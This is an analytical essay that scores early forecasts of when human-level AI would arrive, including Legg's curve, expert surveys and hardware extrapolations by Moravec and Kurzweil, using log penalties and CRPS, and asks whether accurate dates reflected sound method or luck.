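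Some popular summaries of a forecast can't be scored in this way. Taggart and colleagues prove that no sound score exists for a mean while the event is still to come. Two people can give the same probabilities for every year up to 2026 but have very different means, because one expects a long delay if AI hasn't arrived by then. Nothing that has happened so far can show whose mean is better. Statisticians have shown that the mode has no sound score even after the event. Legg's two headline numbers were a mode and a mean, so his forecast can be scored only because he also described the shape of his distribution.

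Medians and other percentiles don't have this problem, which is one reason to use the medians from the polls. Another is that a few very late answers can raise a mean a lot. Müller and Bostrom let respondents choose any year up to 5000, and the mean year for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2081, while the median was 2040.

### The probability used up by the end of 2026

The log-normal curve fitted to Legg's 2009 numbers gives a 50% chance that human-level AI arrives before the end of 2026. The simplest way to get a figure from the surveys is to draw a straight line between their published medians. In Alexander Kruel's survey, the median years were 2025 for a 10% chance and 2035 for a 50% chance, so the probability rises four percentage points a year and reaches 14% by the end of 2026. The corresponding medians in Müller and Bostrom's survey were 2022 and 2040, which gives 19%.

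The table also includes Legg's 2011 interview answer, which had a longer tail than his curve, and an invented forecast that puts 1% on every year from 2012 to 2111. The invented forecast's score is what someone would get if they knew only that human-level AI would come within a century.

| Forecast | Chance of arrival by the end of 2026 | Log penalty if it hasn't arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Legg's curve, 2009 | 50% | 0.70 |
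| Legg's interview answer, 2011 | 42% | 0.54 |
| Kruel's interviews, 2011–12 | 14% | 0.15 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 19% | 0.21 |
| 1% a year from 2012 | 15% | 0.16 |

Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a higher chance of human-level AI arriving by the end of 2026 than Kruel's did, even though their median was later (2040 versus 2035). Comparing medians alone can hide this and often exaggerates how much people disagree about the near future.

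If human-level AI hasn't arrived, Kruel's respondents score better than Legg. They left 86% of their probability for later years and Legg's curve left 50%, a ratio of 1.7. If a judge decides that it arrived during 2026, Legg scores better by the same ratio, because his curve gives that year 6.9% and Kruel's medians give it 4%. In either case, the evidence so far only weakly favors one forecast over the other.

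The invented forecast does almost as well as Kruel's respondents at this stage, because any forecast that put human-level AI later than now scores well, however little thought went into it.

The score has the same weakness when applied to a later forecast. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra estimated a 10% chance of "transformative AI" by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, according to the blogger Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors*. If the first 10% is spread evenly over the years to 2031, her penalty by the end of 2026 is only 0.06, less than any in the table. Yet Alexander wrote in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that a date centred on the 2050s no longer seems plausible. He took account of how fast AI has improved, which doesn't affect the score because it depends only on whether transformative AI has arrived.

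### Scores for four possible arrival dates

The next table gives the log penalty for each forecast if human-level AI turns out to arrive in 2026, 2028, 2035 or 2050.

| Forecast | 2026 | 2028 | 2035 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg's curve | 2.7 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| Legg's interview answer | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Kruel's interviews | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| Müller and Bostrom | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
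| 1% a year from 2012 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

The CRPS values below are in years, calculated for an arrival in the middle of the year, with the survey lines extended beyond 90% at the same slope.

| Forecast | 2026 | 2028 | 2035 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg's curve | 1.4 | 1.6 | 5.2 | 19.1 |
| Legg's interview answer | 3.6 | 3.4 | 4.1 | 11.8 |
| Kruel's interviews | 8.3 | 7.0 | 4.7 | 7.1 |
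| Müller and Bostrom | 10.2 | 9.0 | 6.2 | 6.6 |
| 1% a year from 2012 | 20.9 | 19.6 | 15.4 | 9.7 |

Legg's curve scores best by a wide margin if human-level AI arrives in 2026 or 2028. Kruel's respondents overtake it on the log score if the arrival is in 2032, and on the CRPS if it is in 2035. Müller and Bostrom's respondents overtake Legg's curve on both scores if the arrival is in 2036, though only barely on the CRPS.

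These crossover dates are close to when many people now expect human-level AI. In February 2026, 59 people prominent in AI safety and existential risk gave the year by which they thought there was an even chance of AI that could fully automate over 90% of the jobs of 2025. Their median answer was 2033. If human-level AI arrives that year, Legg's curve will have a slightly worse log penalty than Kruel's medians (3.5 against 3.2) but a better CRPS (3.8 years against 5.0), so people could reasonably disagree about which forecast was better.

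If human-level AI arrived in 2050, the order would be very different. Legg's curve would come last on both scores, behind even the invented forecast, because it puts only about 0.1% on that year. His interview answer would have the best log penalty because he spread 40% over the 22 years up to and including 2050. The 10% he left for later years would not help.

The straight lines create some false precision. On Kruel's line, the probability per year falls from 4% in 2035 to 1.1% in 2036, a drop nobody would have intended. As a result, Legg's curve regains its lead on the log score if the arrival falls between 2036 and 2038. An arrival in 2025 instead of 2026 would raise the penalty for Kruel's medians from 3.2 to 4.9. The CRPS adds up the gap over all years, so these jumps barely affect it, and it is the safer score to use for the surveys.

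A bigger difficulty is that the columns assume one arrival date for all the forecasters, who had different milestones in mind. Suppose AI reaches Kruel's standard in science and engineering in 2026, Legg's "roughly human level" in 2028 and Müller and Bostrom's "most human professions" in 2035. The CRPS is then 8.3 years for Kruel's respondents, 1.6 for Legg's curve and 6.2 for Müller and Bostrom's respondents. Müller and Bostrom's respondents now score better than Kruel's, although they score worse in the table for each of those three years.

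All these forecasts also came with conditions. Kruel asked people to assume no global catastrophe and, according to AI Impacts, "beneficial political and economic development". If a war stopped AI research in 2027, it would be wrong to count the delay against his respondents' forecasts.

Müller and Bostrom's respondents who answered "never" are also hard to score. Anyone who gives "never" a real chance has an infinite CRPS, because the gap between forecast and outcome persists forever after the event. Taggart and colleagues avoid this by stopping the sum at a fixed date. With a cut-off of 2100, for example, "never" and "after 2100" count as the same answer.

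### What a single arrival can and can't show

The 10% dates in both surveys, 2022 and 2025, have now passed. The respondents gave human-level AI a 90% chance of arriving after those dates, so if it hasn't arrived, this adds only 0.11 to each forecast's log penalty. The penalty becomes large only once most of a forecast's probability lies in the past. If 2037 begins without human-level AI, Legg's curve will have 9% of its probability left, against 49% for Kruel's medians. That won't strictly refute Legg's curve, but Kruel's respondents will have given more than five times as much probability to what happened.

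A single arrival date, even tomorrow, couldn't prove that anyone was well calibrated. An arrival in 2028 would fall between the 10% and 90% dates of Legg's curve, his interview answer and both surveys, so all four forecasts would count as successes even though their medians differed by more than a decade. If Legg's curve had exactly the right odds, and someone could rerun history many times, his log penalty would average about 3.2. An arrival in 2026 would give him a slightly better score of 2.7, but a forecaster with bad judgement could also do that well once by luck.

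One way around this is to grade the same people on many smaller predictions. AI Impacts' 2016 survey asked machine learning researchers when AI would be able to do each of 32 narrower tasks, such as writing a hit song. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Levermore (2023) judged that AI could do ten of them by early 2023, and estimated from the median answers that the researchers had expected about nine.

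Levermore used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 0 for a perfect forecaster and 0.25 for someone who always says 50%. The researchers scored 0.19. They would have scored worse, 0.26 or 0.27, if they had expected every task to take one and a half times as long or two-thirds as long. Randomly shuffling the dates among the tasks raised the score to 0.31, so the researchers also had some idea of which tasks would come first.

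This is better evidence of skill than any single date, but it has limits. Only eight of the tasks had a median probability of 50% or more by then, so Levermore could say little about how accurate the researchers were when they were confident. He also had to decide for himself whether AI could do some tasks. He found no evidence either way on whether people who predict the next few years well are also good at predicting the next few decades.

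The 2016 survey also showed that researchers' forecasts depended on whether they were asked for a year or a probability. AI Impacts asked some of them for the year by which they saw an even chance of human-level AI, and the median answer was 40 years away. It asked others for the probability within 40 years, and the median answer was 30%. Kruel asked for years, as did Müller and Bostrom. If they had asked for probabilities, they might well have got later dates, and so worse scores if human-level AI arrives in the 2020s. Levermore checked ten of the narrower tasks and found the same effect in only half of them, so it isn't reliable enough to correct for.

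### Why early surprises can mislead

The forecasting site Metaculus is another source of many small predictions. An analyst reviewed its 259 AI questions and found 41 about when something would happen, seven of which had resolved. Six of the seven events had come earlier than the site's users expected, and users had given five of them less than a 25% chance of happening that early. AI seems to have been moving much faster than people thought.

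Those seven don't support that conclusion. Most of the questions concerned dates far in the future, so those events could have resolved by now only if they came early. If you invite a hundred people to a party at eight and check at half past seven, everyone who has arrived will be early, however late the rest turn out to be.

The analyst corrected for this by counting the questions that hadn't resolved as well.

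| Chance users gave to the event having happened by then | Questions | Had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | 30 | 3 |
| 25% to 50% | 4 | 1 |
| 50% to 75% | 2 | 1 |
| Over 75% | 5 | 2 |

If we take the middle of each band, users expected about seven of the last eleven events in the table to have happened, and four had. So AI was, if anything, moving more slowly than they expected, though the sample is tiny and changing one disputed question would weaken the result. The result was similar for the site's yes-or-no questions, which don't have this bias. Users expected about 17 of 41 developments to happen, and 11 did. But these weren't 41 independent tests, because progress in one part of AI often goes with progress in others.

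On the questions about quantities, the users had a different fault, which was being far too sure of their predictions. Only two of the 16 results fell inside the range that users thought had a 50% chance of containing the answer, when about eight should have. The results didn't lean in either direction, with eight implying faster or less safe progress than predicted and eight implying the reverse.

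Taggart and colleagues' simulation shows that scoring only early events can favor the worse forecaster. After four months, about 21% of their simulated products had failed. When they scored only those products, the forecaster who always predicted failure too soon had a CRPS of 0.24 months, better than the 0.32 of the forecaster with the correct odds. When they included the products that were still working, the forecaster with the correct odds scored better.

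Judging the early AI forecasts only by the milestones that AI has reached creates the same problem, because it will always favour people who expected things soon. The milestones from the AGI-09 poll that AI has arguably reached all came well before their median forecast dates, but respondents also gave dates for AI surpassing human level, which hasn't happened.

### Forecasts too wide to fail

Some members of the early community said very little about dates because prediction was difficult. In *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2*, a December 2011 draft of a book chapter, Salamon and Muehlhauser wrote that people "may create" human-level AI this century and that there was "a significant probability" of it within a century. "May" is compatible with any outcome, and they didn't say whether "significant" meant 10% or 90%. One reader of the draft objected that the first claim "says so little".

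Muehlhauser and Salamon had good reasons to be vague about when human-level AI would arrive. "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" cites research in which nearly everyone except weather forecasters gave inaccurate and usually overconfident probabilities, and experts often did little better than chance. It tells readers that any gut feeling about the date is probably wrong. Most earlier forecasts assumed that computers would keep getting faster and that faster hardware would bring better software, but the paper assumes neither.

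But they wrote that "uncertainty is not a 'get out of prediction free' card," because people still have to decide whether to save for retirement or spend money on making AI safer. They asked whether readers should plan for even odds of AI within 30 years, or be 99% sure that it wouldn't come by then. Those are the right questions, and the claim that AI may arrive this century doesn't help answer them.

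The 1%-a-year forecast in the tables is one way to turn that claim into numbers. Because it spreads its probability so widely, it scores worse than Legg's curve if AI comes soon. Legg's curve gave 2026 nearly seven times as much probability. But the 1%-a-year forecast gets a tolerable log penalty whichever year of the century AI arrives. It is a reasonable choice for someone with no further information, but a poor one for someone who has more, because a narrower forecast would have been more useful to other people.

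Even a forecast this wide implies a 15% chance of human-level AI by the end of 2026, slightly more than Kruel's respondents gave. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander criticised people who go from "we have no idea what will happen" to "so it will be fine". He pointed out that something whose timing is unknown sometimes happens soon. Salamon and Muehlhauser avoided this mistake by treating their uncertainty as a reason to prepare.

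The Singularity Institute also tried a more informative way to express uncertainty. *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* (Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues, 2009) introduced The Uncertain Future, a website that helped people work out their own probability distributions for when human-level AI would arrive. Users drew separate probability curves for how long Moore's law would last, how much computing a model of the brain would need, and whether a nuclear war or another disaster would interrupt research. The site combined their answers into a range of possible futures.

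A user who knew nothing about one of these subjects could use an expert's view. On the page about disasters, for example, a button loaded the site's interpretation of the astronomer Martin Rees's claim that humanity had a 50% chance of extinction this century. Two users who disagreed about AI could compare their answers to find which assumption they disagreed on.

Rayhawk and colleagues wanted to stop people from becoming attached to one vivid story and criticised Ray Kurzweil for giving dates without probabilities. Many users found that they had given less than half of their total probability to the future they had thought most likely. This can easily happen when a future depends on several steps, even if each is fairly likely to go as expected. If three independent steps each have a 75% chance of going as expected, all three will do so only 42% of the time.

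The site was an early trial with many simplifications, and its users could change the model's inputs but not its structure. If AI arrived by a route that the model left out, careful answers to every question could still produce a bad forecast. The site also didn't commit the institute to any date, since each user got a different curve. Still, it is the best of the cautious approaches, because anyone who saved their curve in 2009 can now score it the same way as Legg's.

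### Yudkowsky's refusal to name years

Yudkowsky wrote in 2000 that people should express beliefs as curves and probabilities, but he later declined to do so for AI. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he called naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity". He feared that any probabilities he put into words would be "stupider" than his intuitions, and he worried that thinking about dates was bad for people's mental health.

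History gives some support to his argument against giving dates. He wrote that people sometimes foresee a new technology, but almost never get the timing right until it is about two years away, and often not even then. Some people expected aeroplanes and nuclear weapons decades too early, while others said two years beforehand that they were fifty years off. He also got the timing wrong in his own forecast for 2008.

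But this argument supports a wide distribution rather than no distribution. Someone who thinks timing is nearly impossible to predict can express that by giving 10% to the next five years and 10% to the years after 2100. Keeping the numbers private may protect a forecaster's intuitions from bad arithmetic, but it also prevents others from correcting them. One reader of the essay remarked that the refusal was surprising from the person who had taught him to bet to avoid self-deception.

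Yudkowsky made one bet that suggests a probability. The economist Bryan Caplan paid him $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI hasn't ended the world before 1 January 2030. Alexander describes this as 50–50 odds on 2030, "albeit not totally seriously". Even taken seriously, the bet would imply a probability below 50%, because Yudkowsky can use the money in the meantime. The bet is also about the end of the world, which requires much more than human-level AI.

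He was willing to say that Cotra's dates were too late. That judgment now looks good, and he deserves credit for making it in 2021, when her report was the leading forecast in the field. But many distributions are earlier than one centred on 2052, and his remark will have been equally right whether human-level AI arrives in 2028 or 2040.

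## Whether the better forecasts came from better methods or luck

Shane Legg's forecast looks like the best of the early ones, but so far it is only weak evidence that his method works. Other forecasts based on the growth of computing power gave dates from 1988 to about 2040. Roughly a quarter of the dates published after 2000 would have fallen in the 2020s even if the forecasters had known nothing about AI.

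### What each method predicted

AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* covers 21 attempts, made between 1970 and 2015, to estimate when AI would reach human level. About half of them start from computer hardware. In 1988, for example, the computer scientist David Waltz expected computers to match the brain in 2017 and thought that human-level AI might take another twenty years. In 2005, Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI for 2029. In 2015, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave it a 50% chance by 2040, partly because he thought there was a 50% chance that the software would follow within ten years of good enough hardware.

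Like Yudkowsky, Peter Voss forecast the success of his own approach. In 2007, when he ran a company trying to build AGI, he said it would take less than ten years and probably less than five. He thought other researchers were making the problem harder than it needed to be and that shortcuts probably existed.

Legg looked at the research of the time and asked what was still missing. Ray Solomonoff, who helped found the theory of machine learning, had tried something similar in 1985. He guessed that researchers would need between one and fifty years to find a general theory of intelligence, and then ten or fifteen more to build a machine that could solve problems nearly as well as people in some technical professions. That put the machine's arrival between 1996 and 2050, a range so wide that the forecast was unlikely to be wrong.

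Hanson extrapolated from past progress. In 2013, Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen used even less information, namely how long people had been trying. In the simplest version of such a model, if researchers have worked on a problem for *T* years without solving it, the chance that it will still be unsolved after another *t* years is

*T* / (*T* + *t*).

The chance of success therefore reaches one half when *t* equals *T*. AI research was about 60 years old, so they got a median of about 60 more years, or 2073, for a clear sign that human-level AI was close.

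| Method | Forecasters | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Matching computers to the brain | Moravec 1988, Yudkowsky 1996, Kurzweil 2005, Bostrom 1998, Waltz 1988 | 2010, 2021, 2029, by about 2033, about 2037 |
| A plan to build AI | Yudkowsky 2001, Voss 2007 | 2008, 2012 to 2017 |
| Reading current research | Legg 2009, Solomonoff 1985 | 2025 to 2028, 1996 to 2050 |
| Polling experts | The polls of 2009 to 2013 | Mostly 2035 to 2050 |
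| Extrapolating from the past | Fallenstein and Mennen 2013, Hanson 2012 | About 2073, centuries away |

If human-level AI arrives by about 2030, Legg and Kurzweil will have been closest. If it takes until the late 2030s, the polls will have been closer, and Waltz closest. The forecasts from people with plans have already proved wrong, and Hanson's forecast of centuries could come true only if progress nearly stopped.

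It isn't clear which method led Legg to his date. AI Impacts attributes it to his reading of neuroscience and AI, without mentioning hardware, but his argument also relied on a graph of supercomputers. He says he formed his view after reading one of Kurzweil's books, so their dates aren't independent successes.

### Hans Moravec and 2010

The first evidence against hardware extrapolation is the record of the roboticist Hans Moravec, who used the method for over thirty years. In 1978 he projected that hardware equal to the brain would be cheap within ten years. If software kept pace, he expected machines that could think as well as people to start appearing then, but none did.

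He tried again in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. From his comparison of the retina with computer programs, he estimated that the brain does 10¹³ operations a second, and he expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010. *Timeline of AI timelines* lists 2010 as his date for human-level AI, and people usually quote it that way, but it may have been only when he expected the fastest machines to be powerful enough. AI Impacts describes the book's predictions as similar to one he made in 2009, that AI would rival human intelligence well before 2050.

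If anything, he was too cautious about when those machines would arrive. Yudkowsky has dated the first computer of that speed to 2008, but Japan's Earth Simulator exceeded that speed in 2002. Nobody had anything close to human-level AI in 2002 or 2010.

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) gave a later date, predicting that the necessary hardware would be available in cheap machines in the 2020s. Part of the difference comes from asking about cheap computers instead of supercomputers, which is reasonable, since few researchers can use the fastest machine in the world. But it shows how much the method leaves to the forecaster, who has to choose an estimate of the brain's speed, a price for the computer and a delay for the software. Each choice can move the date by a decade or more.

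The estimates of the brain's speed alone cover a huge range.

| Source of the estimate | Operations a second |
|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ |
| Moravec's later figure, which Bostrom used | 10¹⁴ |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Bostrom's count of signals between brain cells | 10¹⁷ |
| Detailed simulation of the whole brain | 2 × 10¹⁹ |

The highest figure is two million times the lowest, a difference of 21 doublings. At 18 months per doubling, two people who agreed completely about the future of computers could still give dates 31 years apart.

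The dates that look best today came from people who used high estimates of the brain's computing power. Yudkowsky expected the hardware in 2025 when he used 10¹⁷, and his date moved to 2008 after he cut that figure by a factor of at least a thousand. Today's AI systems work too differently from a brain to confirm that 10¹⁷ was right. The high estimates pushed people's forecasts later, which happened to offset their optimism about software.

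### Yudkowsky's argument that such estimates never work

In 2021, Yudkowsky argued in "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines" that nobody should use the brain to predict when AI will arrive. He wrote most of the essay as imagined conversations, including one with Moravec in 1988 and another with Open Philanthropy, the foundation that had commissioned Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report. He wrote the replies from both himself. One reader complained that this format makes it harder to find the real points of disagreement and is open to abuse.

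Yudkowsky's main argument is that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power an AI needs given that knowledge. People can plot the first on a graph, and Moravec had a graph of only that one. Yudkowsky compares him to someone who searches for lost keys under a street lamp because the light is better there.

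Knowing how much computing the brain does helps little with the last quantity, since an AI may use its computing power in a completely different way. Yudkowsky points out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude from this that human-level AI should arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He thinks comparing operations per second seems more sensible only because people know less about how brains and future AIs use those operations.

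The change in AI methods since 1988 supports Yudkowsky's argument. Back then, a programmer typically wrote a chess program and ran it. Today, companies first train a model, which takes vastly more computing power than the model needs to answer a question. Moravec left training out of his estimate because he had no reason to expect it. Cotra included it, but Yudkowsky replied that researchers would probably switch methods again before 2050, and that she couldn't estimate how much computing power a method nobody had invented would need. He thought combining several such estimates into one wide distribution didn't help if they all measured the wrong thing.

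Moravec could reasonably reply that because computers improve exponentially, even a large mistake about the brain moves the date only modestly. If his estimate is wrong by a factor of a thousand, that is ten doublings, or about ten years if speed doubles every year. This tolerance for error is the most attractive feature of hardware extrapolation, and few other methods share it. On this reasoning he could widen his forecast to 2000–2020, but 2020 also passed without human-level AI.

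The imagined Open Philanthropy points out that Yudkowsky is inconsistent in claiming both that its estimate contains almost no information and that its date of about 2050 is too late. If the method in the report would work, AI should arrive by roughly 2050, and better methods could only make it arrive sooner, so the estimate would be useful. Yudkowsky concedes that there is "some justice" in this. He now says that the estimate provides very little information, and that he separately believes the date is too late.

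The blogger Scott Alexander replied to the essay in February 2022 and gave Cotra's approach some credit. He argued that human inventions usually end up within a few orders of magnitude of their natural equivalents in efficiency, and that more computing power has driven AI progress fairly reliably. If both are true, the brain is a rough guide to how much computing power AI needs. The second assumption has held up very well since then.

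Yudkowsky also suspected that people choose their dates for psychological reasons and then find numbers to fit. He cites a rule that any forecast will put AI about thirty years away, which he credits to Charles Platt, the writer who had teased Vinge about AI forecasts. Individual forecasts vary more than this. Alexander observed that Moravec's was only 22 years ahead and Waltz's was 49, as quoted in *Hans Moravec*, an index page for his blog. But the median forecast was thirty years ahead in AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a revised version of the collection that Armstrong and Sotala used, and people writing before 2000 expected about as long a wait as people writing later.

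In the essay, Yudkowsky mostly suspected that scaling up the exact design of OpenAI's GPT models would produce something like a GPT-4, but not much better. Developers have since built much better models than GPT-4, partly by scaling up and partly by rewarding models for correct answers. He also named mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of a network for each piece of text, as one idea he didn't expect to succeed, but many of the largest models now use it. These misses support his claim that people can't foresee which methods will succeed, but they also suggest that he underestimated what more computing power could do with existing methods.

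### What computing power contributed

Yudkowsky is right that an estimate of the brain's computing power can't give a date for human-level AI, but graphs of computing power did track one of the main causes of progress. Language models improved largely because companies trained bigger networks on more data with more chips.

AI Impacts' *How AI timelines are estimated* (2015) uses the game of go to show how faster hardware can make up for weaker software. A weak program on a very fast computer can play as well as a strong program on a slow one. Human-level AI might therefore need much more computing power than a brain or much less, depending on how good the software is. But faster computers also let researchers succeed with cruder ideas and, as Legg pointed out in 2009, test more ideas. This is a reason to expect AI to improve as hardware does, even without knowing how fast the brain is.

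Armstrong and Sotala distinguished between "grind", which takes hard work and money, and insight, which requires a new idea. People are quite good at predicting how long grind will take. For instance, publishers usually have a reasonable idea of when a video game will be ready, even though making one involves a lot of creative work. Forecasters who relied on hardware trends treated AI as grind, and Armstrong and Sotala objected that they seldom showed that no further insights were necessary.

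Their example of an insight that nobody could schedule was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They guessed from the problem's age that it probably wasn't about to be solved. Fourteen years later, in November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved it with the help of Anthropic's Claude.

AI turned out to need both new insights and routine work. Researchers had to discover how to train networks with many layers, and the transformer design of 2017 made a large difference. After that, companies made a surprising amount of progress through routine work. Nobody in 1998 or 2009 could have known how many insights were still missing. Supercomputers passed Bostrom's low estimate of the brain's computing power in 2005 and his high one in 2018. If human-level AI hasn't arrived, the software is already at least 21 years behind the hardware by the low estimate and at least eight by the high one.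 Legg and Bostrom could not have calculated that delay.

Hardware did at least give people a reason to keep thinking about human-level AI. In a review for Open Philanthropy of past forecasts, Muehlhauser (2016) found that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility after about 1973, partly because of the field's early disappointments. The collection he examined contains only three forecasts from 1971 to 1992, two by Moravec and one by Waltz, and all three were hardware extrapolations.

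### How many dates would land in the 2020s by chance

If enough people guess, some will be close. The best evidence on how people guessed comes from Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, who searched the literature on behalf of the Singularity Institute and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of them with dates. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range. Experts made 62 of the dated predictions, and journalists, writers and amateurs made the other 33.

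Of the experts, 21 (34%) expected AI in 16 to 25 years, as did 13 of the non-experts (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed followed the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts had shown no sign of predicting better than non-experts. They explained that people develop good judgement when they quickly find out whether they were right, as chess players and weather forecasters do, and that nobody predicting human-level AI had received such feedback.

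One explanation for the clustering is that a date 20 years away is near enough to make the forecaster's work seem important but too far off for a wrong forecast to embarrass them during their career. Armstrong and Sotala found little support for a rival theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could test fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

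In the revised collection, however, the median forecast made since 2000 was 2033 for researchers working on AGI and 2051 for other AI researchers. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* also found that people in AI generally gave dates at least a decade earlier than people outside the field, excluding futurists. So expertise affected the answers, though that doesn't show it made them more accurate.

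These figures allow a rough estimate of how often an uninformed guess would land in the 2020s. For someone writing in 2004, that decade was exactly 16 to 25 years away, and 34 of the 95 predictions (36%) looked that far ahead. For someone writing in 2009, as Legg did, only half of the decade fell in the popular range. If the other 61 predictions are spread evenly over all the other waits of up to 60 years, the chance for a guess made in 2009 is

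5 × 3.6% + 5 × 1.3% ≈ 24%.

The revised collection has 41 forecasts from 2000 onwards. Each had about a one-in-four chance of naming a year in the 2020s by luck, so we would expect around ten to do so. Luck would also put around five within two years of any particular date in the middle of the decade.

Suppose human-level AI arrives in the 2020s. Suppose also that one forecaster in ten had real insight and a 60% chance of naming the right decade, while everyone else had a 25% chance. Then only about 21% of the forecasters who named the right decade would have had insight. That is about twice the original 10%, so a correct forecast would be some evidence of insight, but most of the successful forecasters would still have been lucky.

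Legg's mean date of 2028 was also close to the median of all 95 predictions, which was 2030 both before and after AI Impacts removed duplicates and other doubtful entries. Someone who knew nothing about AI would have been only two years away from Legg's date by choosing that median.

The forecasts weren't independent of one another. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 forecasts in the revised collection came from the earliest AI scientists, a close group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, or the people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The futurists read each other's work, so if one was right, several others were likely to be right for the same reason or through the same luck.

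Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, proposed another way to look for luck, which is to ask whether the forecast would still have worked if history had gone slightly differently. They thought Moore's law would survive most such changes as long as there was a market economy. Legg's date looks more fragile. If video games hadn't created a mass market for graphics cards, researchers in 2012 would have had much less computing power for training neural networks, and the progress of the following decade might have come years later. Legg deserves some credit for mentioning graphics cards in 2009, but he couldn't have known how quickly researchers would take advantage of them.

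### What else the better forecasters did

The main reason not to dismiss Legg's record as luck is that he predicted more than a single year. He said that large learnt models and reinforcement learning would be central, and they were. He also predicted when computers would reach a certain speed and when a "proto-AGI" would appear, and both came a few years later than he expected. An uninformed guesser could have named 2025 but would have been unlikely to get this much else roughly right.

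He also gave a probability distribution, which didn't make his date more accurate but showed how sure he was. Carl Shulman could then tell him that he was too sure, which wouldn't have been possible if he had named only a year.

Legg and Vinge kept their original dates, while Yudkowsky moved his from 2025 to 2008. His mistake was his reason for moving it, which was an unpublished argument about his own abilities. Keeping a first forecast was not always better, though. Hanson still held his position in 2019, after several of the researchers he had asked told him that their fields were speeding up, and he would have done better to change his mind.

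People are also bad at judging their own projects. Armstrong and Sotala noted that managers often estimate quite well how long a project will take if they aren't directly involved in it. Yudkowsky and Voss were both forecasting the success of their own ideas, while Legg was forecasting the progress of a whole field, in which many people could fail without changing when human-level AI arrived. A year later he co-founded DeepMind, which sped up the field, so if his forecast comes true, he will have helped to make it happen.

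The programmer Dan Luu compared forecasting methods across a much wider range of subjects. He took futurists from a list on Wikipedia and graded their old predictions strictly as written. Kurzweil got 7% right, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. Luu then looked at people whose predictions he remembered as accurate. The programmer Steve Yegge got about half of his predictions right, and Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s foresaw much of how the internet would develop.

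Luu found that the poor forecasters applied one or two big ideas, such as exponential growth, to subjects they understood only superficially. In 2001, for instance, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would soon rise by more than a year. Luu put the actual increase in the United States at 0.2 years. The poor forecasters also seldom examined their past mistakes. The better forecasters knew their subject in detail and were hard on themselves when they were wrong.

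Legg fits the description of a good forecaster quite well, since he worked in the field and reviewed his predictions every year. Yudkowsky in 2001 fits the description of a bad one. But Luu chose the successful forecasters from memory, so he probably overlooked well-informed people who were wrong. Voss, for example, also knew a lot about AI, but his forecast was wrong.

Kurzweil's score also shows that getting a single date right proves little. If human-level AI arrives in 2029, as he predicted, he will have made one of the most accurate forecasts on record despite being wrong, by Luu's grading, about nearly everything else. Other graders were more lenient. Armstrong and colleagues asked volunteers to assess his predictions and considered the results surprisingly good, though much worse than Kurzweil's own assessment. Luu objected to this sort of leniency. When Armstrong repeated the exercise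 with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, the volunteers' average verdict was "true" for only three of 105.

The same 2014 study examined four other famous predictions about AI. One came from the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which founded the field. The people who wrote it were among the best-qualified in the world, but they expected major progress in a single summer and were badly wrong. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider with a background in continental philosophy, criticised the field's methods in 1965 and was largely right. Armstrong and colleagues admit that, by any reasonable standard, people at the time should have trusted the Dartmouth group more. Muehlhauser was impressed by the reasoning in Dreyfus's report, but he wasn't sure he would have believed it, or even read it, in the 1960s.

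Armstrong and colleagues also concluded that forecasts from explicit models are better than those from expert judgement. That is good general advice, but it wouldn't have helped anyone choose between the early dates for AI, because Moravec's extrapolation and Hanson's percentages were explicit models and Legg relied heavily on judgement.

### From too early to too slow

AI researchers partly deserve their reputation for promising too much too soon, but some of the best-known examples are unreliable. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and Muehlhauser found many other errors in the article, including the wrong first name for Alan Turing.

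The record of failures is also lopsided, because until human-level AI arrives, a forecast can fail only by giving a date that was too early. All 15 failed predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's collection were therefore too early, and they would have been even if most forecasters had given dates that were too late.

Recent short-term forecasts don't have this problem, and most of those that Todd checked in October 2026 had underestimated progress. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

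Todd had also predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was more optimistic than most forecasts, but the best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and had reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

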